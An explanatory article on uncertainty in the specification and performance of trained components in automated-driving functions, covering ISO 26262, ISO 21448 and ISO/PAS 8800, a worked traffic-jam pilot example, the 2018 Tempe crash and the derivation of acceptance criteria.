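# Uncertainty in the specification and performance of trained models in safety-related automotive functions, and how it is controlled

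## Trained functions in cars and the two kinds of doubt about them

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use machine learning for much of their perception and some of their decisions. Trained models find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images, read traffic signs, predict where other road users will go and, in some designs, plan the car's own path. A *trained component* consists of the part of a vehicle function whose behaviour comes from data and the conventional software that prepares that part's inputs and processes its outputs. It can contribute to an accident even when the hardware works and the code does what its programmers intended.

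Engineers who have to show that the component is safe face two kinds of doubt. *Specification uncertainty* is doubt about whether the stated requirements, assumptions and data describe safe behaviour completely and correctly. *Performance uncertainty* is doubt about how often the component will fail to meet the specification. Testing helps mostly with performance uncertainty, because a test compares the component with a requirement. The component can pass every test even if the requirement omits something.

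### From camera image to brake

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), produced for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a stop-sign detector, which has a typical processing chain. Pre-processing software evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It may also reject an image that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera. The trained model then draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. Its output goes into a database of tracked objects, along with information from other channels. Decision software reads the database and commands the actuators. The detector can miss a sign, report one that does not exist or put a real one in the wrong place, and each of these errors can create a hazard. Missing a sign in a single frame need not matter, because the camera delivers many frames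 of the same sign. The sample requirement is therefore correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres on the planned path.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that pedestrian detection is trained rather than programmed because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is. Rules only partly define human categories of this sort, and people need examples to convey the rest. A rule based on legs, height and upright posture, for instance, could miss a wheelchair user under an umbrella.

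The examples do not make up for the missing rules. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. For example, "report any obstacle taller than 20 centimetres" applies even to obstacles that nobody has photographed. A training set is finite, and nothing guarantees that it represents the road. It may include few dangerous situations because they are rare, and the road can change after engineers collect the data. Salay and Czarnecki argue that successful training does not count as verification either, because the procedure fits the model to the same examples that would be used to check it. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, add that the training data and the model's architecture contain unstated assumptions about the world.

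Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a missing specification limits verification and testing. They took the methods that ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, recommends for software, weighted them by strength of recommendation and judged which would still apply. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable model, such as a neural network, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods. These figures rest on the two researchers' own judgement of each method, but they are a good reason to specify as much as possible, since even an opaque model can be tested against a stated requirement.

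### The running example: a traffic-jam pilot

The example here is a motorway traffic-jam pilot; the function and its figures are invented. It drives the car in queues at up to 60 km/h on motorways with a central barrier, by day and by night, in dry weather or light rain. These are the stated conditions under which it is designed to run, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). The driver may look away from the road. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds of a prompt to take over, the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, braking to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on.

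The pilot must brake for a person on the carriageway, and a trained component finds that person in images from a front camera. At 60 km/h the car covers 16.7 metres per second. It travels 8.3 metres in the half second between report and braking, then 23.1 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so it needs about 31.5 metres to stop. The engineers therefore require the component to report a person in the car's path at a distance of 40 metres or more, with a position error of at most one metre. That leaves a reserve of 8.5 metres, which the car covers in about ten frames at 20 frames per second.

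The requirement looks reasonable but is incomplete. People in a traffic jam get out of their vehicles, and one of them may step out from between two lorries 15 metres ahead. The requirement does not define what the component must do in that case. Because of this gap in the specification, a detector could meet the requirement perfectly and the car could still hit the person. The requirement does cover a person standing in plain view at 40 metres in dark clothing at night, but the detector may miss them, which is a problem of performance.

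### Insufficiencies and what triggers them

The vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An *insufficiency* is a shortcoming in specification or performance that can lead to harm even though nothing is broken. An *insufficiency of specification* is an incomplete or wrong requirement. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a study of error models for automated driving, gives the example of an inadequate braking level for a given scenario. A *performance insufficiency* is a limitation of technical capability, such as an object detector with too low a detection rate. Either may have no effect for years, until a *triggering condition* on the road, such as bad weather or an unusual-looking object, turns it into hazardous behaviour. The definitions are circular. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that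 the standard explains hazardous behaviour through insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and explains both of these through hazardous behaviour.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, connect insufficiencies, which are properties of the product, to uncertainty, which is a state of knowledge. They trace insufficiencies of specification to a *semantic gap* between what people intend, often without saying so, and the narrower range of things they manage to specify. The gap widens as the environment and the system become more complex and as more decisions pass from a human to the machine. They trace performance insufficiencies to a lack of predictability in the model, which may fail on events it has not seen before or react differently to nearly identical inputs.

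### The safety contract

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) treats safety as a contract under which the component must provide certain guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. This contract can be written as a short formula that has a place for both kinds of doubt.

**For all inputs i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))**

Here i is any input the component could receive. For the pilot, this is any camera image together with the circumstances in which it is taken. A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions about the ODD and the technical system. M(i) is the output of the trained component, including post-processing, and G is true if that output satisfies the guarantees. If A(i) is false, the implication holds whatever the component does. In dense fog, which is outside its ODD, the pilot could miss every person and still satisfy the contract. Burton therefore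 asks for separate arguments that the assumptions are valid and remain valid during operation.

No realistic perception model keeps its guarantees on every input, and nobody could check them all. Burton's second version therefore asks for a probability:

**P(G(i, M(i)) is true, given that A(i) is true) ≥ AC**

Each input has a weight that reflects how often it occurs in the ODD. The left side is the total weight of the inputs that meet the assumptions and on which the component keeps its guarantees, divided by the total weight of all inputs that meet the assumptions. AC is the *acceptance criterion*, here the lowest tolerable probability of success. For a whole vehicle, the criterion is more often a tolerable rate of harm per hour or kilometre. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO 21448 "stays vague" on how to get from that rate to a criterion for a single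 component.

| Part of the formula | In the traffic-jam pilot | What may be wrong | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the assumptions | Motorway, at most 60 km/h, at most light rain | No assumption mentions the film of salt on a winter windscreen | Specification |
| G, the guarantees | Report a person at 40 metres or more, to within one metre | Nothing covers a person who steps out at 15 metres | Specification |
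| P, the input distribution | How often the car meets a person by day and by night | People leave their cars at night more often than the engineers supposed | Specification |
| AC, the acceptance criterion | The required probability of a timely report | The limit is too lax, or the parties dispute it | Specification |
| M, the trained component | The person detector | It misses a person in dark clothing whom A and G cover | Performance |

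The input distribution is easy to overlook, but it can strongly affect the failure rate, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the detector reports a person too late, or never, in 1 of 1,000 encounters by day and in 10 of 1,000 by night. If one encounter in ten happens at night, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per thousand. If the true share is three in ten, the same model has a failure rate of 3.7 per thousand, nearly twice as high. Burton and Herd discuss this doubt separately as *assurance uncertainty*, which means not knowing the difference between the estimated failure rate and the real one. However, they attribute it to the complexity of the input space, which also causes gaps in A, and the table follows that reasoning.

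The simplest estimate from testing divides the number of failures among the test inputs that meet A by the number of those inputs, so each input has equal weight. With the same figures, a test set with as many encounters by night as by day would give 5.5 failures per thousand, which is misleading because real roads have a different mix. Burton accepts equal weights as a simplification and concludes that engineers should choose the test inputs to mirror the expected distribution.

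Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, put the weighting into the contract. They divide the ODD into situations by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight situations, each with its own guarantee. They combine the eight guarantees into an overall figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The division assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation. For the pilot, "night" would probably be too coarse for this assumption to hold, because a lit junction and an unlit stretch of motorway pose different tasks.

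Gaps in the training data are a borderline case. If the training images contain nobody crouching beside a wheel, the detector may overlook such a person. Although this error appears in M, Burton and Herd count the gap in the data as a form of specification insufficiency, because the choice of data implicitly specifies what the model should learn.

### Chance and ignorance

A better-known division is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensor, as when spray from a lorry hides a person in one frame but not in the next, and more data do not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Herd and colleagues quantify it with a calculus in which, at the usual setting for a question with two answers, the uncertain share of an opinion after n observations is 2/(n + 2).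 This share is 0.1 after 18 observations and 0.001 after 1,998.

Uncertainty about either specification or performance can be aleatoric, arising from chance, or epistemic, arising from ignorance. Doubt about the detector's performance is partly aleatoric, because of the spray, and partly epistemic, because the engineers may have tested it on only a few nights. In the specification, the forgotten person between the lorries is a case of ignorance, while the number of people who leave their cars varies by chance from one jam to the next, even if the engineers know the average exactly. A dispute over how much remaining risk is tolerable fits neither category, because the parties may agree on every fact. Burton and Herd count such competing objectives among the causes of specification insufficiency. They also borrow a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow, which runs from pure chance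 to cases where even the structure of the problem is unknown. A narrow confidence interval belongs near the pure-chance end, and it cannot show whether the test drives took place on the right roads.

### Three standards and their state in December 2026

ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions may be random hardware failures or systematic faults such as software bugs. Engineers identify hazards, rate the risk of each and use more rigorous development methods for higher ratings, from Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A to ASIL D. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe, so a detector that runs exactly as its developers built it but fails to detect a person falls outside its scope. The draft of the next edition keeps this boundary. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional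 safety — Part 8* (2026), which entered a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, excludes the nominal performance of the systems.

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the case that ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in specification or performance. Its introduction names machine learning as a technology to which these insufficiencies are particularly relevant. The standard applies to functions that need awareness of their surroundings, from simple assistance to full automation, and covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not cyberattacks. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), a study of risk in specifying how automated cars should behave, the standard has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for specification insufficiencies.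 A revision is at an early stage, and ISO has been studying a working draft since 3 July 2026.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) adapts and extends both standards for the AI elements in a vehicle. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a safety life cycle, a method for deriving requirements and guidance on data. It leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the vehicle level. It sets no detailed requirements for process or product, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast, so assessors have no list of prescribed values to check. Each project has to build its own *assurance argument*, the structured, auditable reasoning from evidence to the claim that the function is acceptably safe.

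The document is a Publicly Available Specification, a step below a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned a plan to reissue it as a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026 the committee registered two projects to replace it with full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will cover definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will cover general requirements. Later parts are to refine these for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are only at the registration stage, so the 2024 text remains the one to use. A companion report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), began as a project in June.

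### Means of control while the car drives

Some of both doubts will remain when the car goes on sale, and engineers have three ways to keep them from leading to harm. *Monitoring* checks inputs, outputs or surroundings during driving and raises an alarm, for instance when camera images differ from the training data and the assumptions in A may no longer hold. *Bounding* limits what an output can be or cause, even when the model is wrong and G fails. One example is a separate radar-based brake that the pilot's trained component cannot overrule. *Restricting the conditions* narrows A, so the pilot might run only by day until the engineers have better evidence about night driving.

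## Telling a specification gap from a performance gap

When the traffic-jam pilot fails to brake for a person, the engineers can rewrite a requirement, collect more images, retrain the detector, add a second sensor or forbid the function at night. Each repair works against only some causes. If a person steps out between two lorries 15 metres ahead, a better detector would not save them, because the car cannot stop in time from 60 km/h. A rule limiting speed beside standing lorries might, because with the same reaction time and braking the car can stop within 15 metres from about 38 km/h. The engineers therefore have to find out whether the gap is in the specification or the performance before they choose a repair.

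### Three layers of doubt

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) arranges the sources of uncertainty in three layers. The top layer, *input space and task*, is the formal description of the component's environment and what it has to do there. The middle layer is the *data* for training and testing, and the bottom layer is the *model*. Any statement about the model's performance depends on the quality of the data, and any statement about the data depends on how well the formal description represents real driving conditions.

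Herd and Burton give the example of a network that correctly classifies 99% of the pedestrians in a benchmark. Even if the rest of the car can cope with the remaining 1%, the figure may be a poor basis for a safety argument. Accuracy on the road can differ from the measured accuracy if the network's confidence values are badly calibrated, the test images are unrepresentative, or the engineers have misunderstood where the car will drive. Herd and Burton therefore discount confidence in the lower layers by the doubt in the layers above, which tends to increase the stated uncertainty.

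### Four questions, from the top layer down

Burton adds two links to the chain of insufficiency and triggering condition. The first is a cause, such as too little training data, that leaves the insufficiency in the model. The second is post-processing that fails to compensate for the wrong output. Investigators have to follow this chain backwards. They first rule out broken hardware and ordinary software bugs, which ISO 26262 covers, and then ask four questions.

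1. Did the specification require the right behaviour? A useful test is to suppose that the component had met its requirements perfectly. If the car would still have done harm, the specification has a gap, and the repair is a new requirement for the component or the vehicle. Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as a requirement that says too little. It does not define a pedestrian, the distance, the tolerable degree of occlusion or the number of successive misses that the car can survive.
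2. Did the data and labels express that behaviour? If they did not, as when no training image shows a person crouching beside a wheel, the engineers have to add or relabel images and retrain. They must also check the test set, because the same omission there would hide the problem.
3. Did the inputs meet the stated assumptions? If they did not, as in dense fog, the repair is a monitor or restriction that keeps the pilot from driving in such conditions. If the engineers never stated the assumption, as with the film of salt on the windscreen, the specification has a gap as well.
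4. Did the model fail even so? If the detector misses a person in dark clothing at 40 metres, and the data contain plenty of such people, the gap is one of performance. More training, another architecture or a second sensor may close it.

Investigators should ask all four questions even after they have found a gap, because one accident can involve more than one. A failure under the fourth question can also require them to revisit the first. If no available detector can meet the requirement, the rest of the car has to allow for missed detections. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd include a separate claim in the assurance argument that the engineers know the component's performance limits well enough to keep the vehicle safe despite them.

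### Where a wrong label belongs

Researchers disagree about whether inaccurate labels are a specification gap or a performance gap. Burton and Herd count them, like gaps in the data, as a form of specification insufficiency. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, list poor labelling alongside biased data and insufficient training as causes of a network's limitations, which makes it a performance problem. The disagreement comes from what the model is compared with. The model receives no requirement other than its labels, so a wrong label misstates the requirement. But an assessor who has a correct written requirement would treat the wrong label as a production error that makes the model fall short of that requirement.

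The right repair depends on why the label is wrong. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda and colleagues classify 18 types of annotation error in automotive perception. They added guidelines and tools to the list of causes after consulting industry experts. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) traces inconsistent labels to differing interpretations of the annotation across annotators, teams or tools.

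Suppose some of the pilot's annotators draw a box around a person sitting half out of an open car door and others do not. If the guideline does not cover the case, the specification has a gap, and a second round of labelling under the same guideline would reproduce the disagreement. If the guideline is clear but the labelling tool shifts every box by a metre, the engineers can correct the tool and the labels without changing the requirement.

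Systematic label errors are more dangerous than random ones because the model learns them as a pattern. If the test labels contain the same error, the test scores the model's mistake as correct. Correcting for label errors statistically requires an independent estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

### Why a model fails at a task it was given

Pavlitska and colleagues use a list of five limitations of neural networks in driving perception, and it can serve as a checklist for the fourth question:

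- *Lack of generalisation*: the network performs worse on scenes that differ from its training data, such as rare events.
- *Lack of efficiency*: a large network needs a lot of computing power and may answer too late. For the pilot, an additional delay of half a second would use up the whole reserve of 8.5 metres.
- *Lack of explainability*: engineers cannot follow how the network reaches its output. This is not directly hazardous, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to find.
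- *Lack of plausibility*: the network reports physically impossible things with high confidence, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.
- *Lack of robustness*: small changes to the input alter the output. Some are deliberate, like a sticker that makes the network take a vehicle for empty road.

Pavlitska and colleagues also separate causes in a network's "nurture" (its data and training) from causes in its "nature" (its architecture). Better data or training can often remove the first kind, but architectural causes are harder to remove, and engineers may have to build protection around the model instead. The same limitation can have either origin. Vulnerability to deliberate manipulation, for instance, may come from how networks draw boundaries between classes rather than from poor training. The paper's list of limitations is one of several competing ones, and its risk ratings rest on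 judgement, so it does not show how often each limitation leads to an accident.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a driving system that Uber was developing. A human operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the recorded data.

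The system assigned each object a class, then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
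| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her by radar, at a speed of 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary or along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
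| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the wheel at 63 km/h |

The system reported no sensor or system failure, and the investigators found no mechanical defect. The crash therefore falls outside the scope of ISO 26262, and the four questions apply.

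The specification did not require the right behaviour. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crossing. Uber could have foreseen the situation because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met such pedestrians, and it trained operators for the hazard. The rule about discarding earlier positions was a second gap because it could work only if an object's classification stayed stable.

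The braking rules were a third example. The system defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber feared the car would react violently to false alarms. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking fully to reduce the impact.

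A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows the combined effect of these rules. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 70 km/h. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have taken more than a second to reach that deceleration, and the impact speed would still have been around 50 km/h. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped fairly little. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

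The second question remains open because the NTSB's analysis of the detection does not trace the wrong classes back to training images or labels. As for the assumptions, Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) on urban roads, by day and night and in most weather, and the car was within those limits at 44 mph on a dry, lit street. But the design also assumed an attentive operator, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The system did not alert her when it began to hold back the brakes.

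The model failed too, because in 5.6 seconds the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB report gives two explanations. Its factual section attributes the misclassifications to the system's lack of provision for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Its analysis says the system could identify pedestrians and cites the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second explanation fits the design better, because the system classified an object before assigning it a goal. On that reading, the crash involved both a performance gap and several specification gaps.

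| Gap | Kind | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| No goal of crossing the road away from a crossing | Specification | The system can assign this goal to a pedestrian |
| A new class erased the earlier positions | Specification | The system keeps them |
| One-second delay, and no full braking to soften an impact | Specification | The system brakes at once, even if only to reduce the impact |
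| Reliance on one attentive operator | Specification | Two operators, and a camera that warns an inattentive driver |
| The woman never classified as a pedestrian | Performance | In a simulation, newer software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact |

The gaps depended on one another. The new crossing goal would not have helped by itself, because it applies only to objects the system classifies as pedestrians. Stable and correct classification might have been enough without the new goal, since even the old software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement. If the system had kept her earlier positions, it would have had a record of her steady movement towards the car's lane, however it classified her.

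Uber ran the simulation itself and reported that the newer software would have braked more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. That software also contained other changes, so the result does not show which repair would have prevented the crash. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the one-second delay, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

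Volvo's own emergency brake could have helped against both kinds of gap, because it did not depend on Uber's classes or goals. Uber had switched the brake off during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems would have interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the brake prevented the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo system on.

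### A function whose correct output can be measured

Some trained components leave much less doubt about the specification. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains, from voltage, current and temperature. A laboratory can check the estimate by measuring the charge that flows in and out of the battery, whereas no instrument can settle whether someone half out of a car door counts as a pedestrian. For the battery network, nearly all the doubt is therefore about performance.

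The researchers tested a trained network that makes each estimate from 300 successive readings. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and measured the root mean square error between the resulting estimates and those from intact data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature faults. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults affected the estimates least, so engineers could not have predicted the effect from the input data alone. The effect also varied during the discharge. Fixing one of the voltage bits mattered only below about 44% charge, because above that level the bit already had the value it was fixed at.

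These results measure the network's sensitivity to damaged inputs, not its accuracy, because they use the network's own estimates as the reference. If the safety contract assumes intact sensors, the errors belong under the third question, and the fix is to detect the damaged input. Skoglund and colleagues propose a simple conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates.

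A little uncertainty about the specification remains even here. Root mean square error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but underestimates are more dangerous because they can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, thermal runaway. The requirement should therefore limit the two errors separately. It should also state the conditions under which the training data are valid, because the data came from only six discharge cycles and batteries change as they age.

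### Whether the split is worth making

In BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling and colleagues argue that engineers identifying hazards should list dangerous vehicle behaviours without asking what causes them. Unnecessary braking, for example, can result from a software bug, a flipped bit in the hardware, a classification error or inaccurate object tracking. If the driver is not watching the road, engineers can hardly rule out any cause in advance, so sorting hazards by cause at this stage lengthens the analysis without shortening the list of hazards. Werling and colleagues also criticise the separate frameworks of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because development teams have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent.

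A team does not need to tell a specification gap from a performance gap when identifying hazards. "The car does not brake for a person crossing the road" belonged on Uber's hazard list whether the cause was a missing goal or a wrong classification. A team that looked only for detection errors might have overlooked the missing goal.

Werling and colleagues concede that measures against faults differ from measures against performance problems, although much of the development work is the same. Their examples of a specification gap and a performance gap also need different repairs. If nobody requires the car to adapt its speed to potholes, the ISO 26262 process finds no malfunction and produces no safeguard, so someone has to add the requirement. A requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre, is clear enough, but no current perception system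 meets it every time. The repair there is to set a tolerable failure rate and design the system to handle the failures.

Redundancy illustrates the difference. In another of the framework's examples, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the person. If the sensors fail independently, the predicted probability of a miss falls to about 1 in 90,000. But if the specification does not require the car to brake for people away from crossings, the car may drive on even when all three sensors detect the person.

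## Setting the limit a trained component must meet

The requirement for the traffic-jam pilot's person detector has to state how often the detector may fail. Engineers derive that figure from the acceptance criterion, which is how much harm people will tolerate from the whole car. Under ISO 21448, each manufacturer has to choose and justify its own acceptance criterion.

### Principles for deciding what is acceptable

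*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles from the standard that can justify an acceptance criterion. The principles lead to different numbers, and some hardly lead to a number.

*Positive risk balance* requires an automated car to cause less harm on average than human drivers do. A German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing in 2017, and the German car industry has largely adopted it. Its main attraction is that accident statistics supply the benchmark, but a fair benchmark is hard to find. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The average human-driven car is also older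 and has weaker safety equipment than a new automated one. It is also unclear how much safer than a human driver an automated car should be. Koopman and Widen cite research in which four to five times safer counted as tolerable and a hundred times safer as broadly acceptable.

The principle *at least as good as existing systems*, often abbreviated GAMAB from the French, comes from railway safety. It requires that a new system carry no more risk than a comparable one already in service. The principle works well for the second version of a traffic-jam pilot, which engineers can compare with the first. For the first version the comparison is doubtful because, as the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* argues, automated driving could count as a new technology rather than a replacement for the driver.

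*Minimum endogenous mortality* uses the lowest death rate of any age group, found at about ten years of age, as its benchmark. The railway standard EN 50126 allows a single technical system to add at most a twentieth of that rate. The resulting limit is absolute, so it is no looser where people drive badly. Using recent German mortality figures, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, put the limit at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person and year. For someone who uses the pilot 400 hours a year, that is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The hourly limit halves if the person drives twice as much, which is odd because the function may be replacing a driver who is less safe than it is.

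*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) requires engineers to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost too much for what it achieves. It is the only one of the four that still requires improvement after the car has beaten its benchmark. But Junietz and colleagues cite a range for ALARP from about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, the level of road deaths, down to 10⁻⁷, the chance of being struck by lightning. These values differ by a factor of a thousand, which is too wide a range to set a detector's limit, so ALARP is more useful as an addition to a numerical requirement.

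Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative, *Effectively No Fleet Incidents*, which can account for how many cars will be on the road. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, it may be unusable where experts cannot make a reasonable judgement.

Regulators have moved towards the human benchmark without fixing a rate, so the manufacturer still has to work out the number. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN rules for automated driving approved in June 2026 require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's. That is stricter than the statistical average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describe drafts that rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. One of the two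 texts, a draft UN Regulation, is not yet final because the six-month objection period opened by a United Nations notice (2026) is still running.

### From human injuries to missed reactions

BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* shows how to do this under a positive risk balance. BMW used it for a traffic-jam pilot much like the running example, although the published figures are illustrative. The calculation has four steps, and the figures used here from the second step on are invented for the pilot.

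1. *Human injury rate.* The framework's example counts 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in 10⁹ hours of manual driving under comparable conditions. That makes 150 / 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For the automated car, crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count.
2. *Safety factor.* The car has to beat the human rate by a chosen factor. With a factor of 3, the whole car may cause 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour.
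3. *Share per hazard scenario.* All the hazards together have to fit into this budget. If "person on the carriageway" gets 10%, it may cause 5 × 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour.
4. *Breakdown.* The engineers divide the share by everything that has to happen, apart from the car's own failure, before someone is hurt.

The fourth step uses this formula:

**injury rate = scenario rate × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)**

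Each probability depends on the event before it. Suppose the pilot meets one person on the carriageway per 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If it fails to react in time, it hits the person in half of the cases, because some people jump clear and some queues stop anyway. Half of the collisions cause a severe or fatal injury. The permitted probability of a missed reaction is then

**5 × 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.002**

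or *at most 2 missed reactions in 1,000 encounters*. A reaction counts as missed if it comes too late for the car to stop. This is a cautious simplification, since a late reaction still helps. If the detector reports the person at 25 metres, the car hits them at about 32 km/h instead of 60.

The limit applies to the whole car, from the camera to the brakes. The running example allocates all of it to the trained component, assuming that the other parts hardly ever fail in these encounters. The component's limit could be looser if the car had a second, independent sensor. The invented detector from the first section would barely meet the limit with 1.9 late or missing reports per 1,000 encounters, but would fail with 3.7, the rate when more of the encounters happen at night.

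ISO 21448 has a similar formula, but it starts from the hourly rate of the hazardous behaviour. For the pilot, that rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one missed reaction in 50 million hours. The two limits are equivalent if the encounter rate is correct. The limit per encounter is more practical for a component because engineers can stage encounters on a test track but cannot drive 50 million hours before the release. *STEAM & MoSAFE* also sets its example limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour given the scenario.

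The breakdown also shows which hazards need a requirement. Werling and colleagues first set the probability of hazardous behaviour to 1, as if the car never reacted. In their example of a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead, this gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, which they accept without a safety measure. For the pilot's case of a person on the carriageway, it gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, fifty times the budget of the whole car. For a hazard of that size, developers must either change the function so that the situation becomes rarer or milder, or require the car to handle it.

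### Discrete and continuous mode

The formula above applies to the framework's *discrete mode*, in which a short event requires a reaction. In *continuous mode*, a hazard can arise at any moment during normal driving, such as while following a lorry. The formula then uses the share of driving time spent in the scenario instead of the scenario rate, and an hourly rate of hazardous behaviour instead of its probability.

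Unnecessary emergency braking is a case of this kind. Suppose the pilot has another vehicle close behind it half of the time, an unnecessary stop leads to a rear-end collision in one case out of five, and one such collision in a hundred causes a severe injury. If this hazard also has a budget of 5 × 10⁻⁹, the permitted rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one unnecessary stop in 200,000 hours. The two limits conflict, because a detector that reports people on weaker evidence will miss fewer of them but cause more braking for shadows.

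*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict in a simulation that includes a jaywalking pedestrian ahead of the car and a vehicle behind it. It finds safety benefits from giving the car a separate limit for each of several levels of injury and adapting its driving to those limits.

### Where the standard for AI begins

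The four steps come before the work that ISO/PAS 8800 describes. Werling and colleagues object that the document assumes someone has already converted the criterion for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that this assumption is wrong for functions that let the driver look away, and that the older standards do not cover the conversion either.

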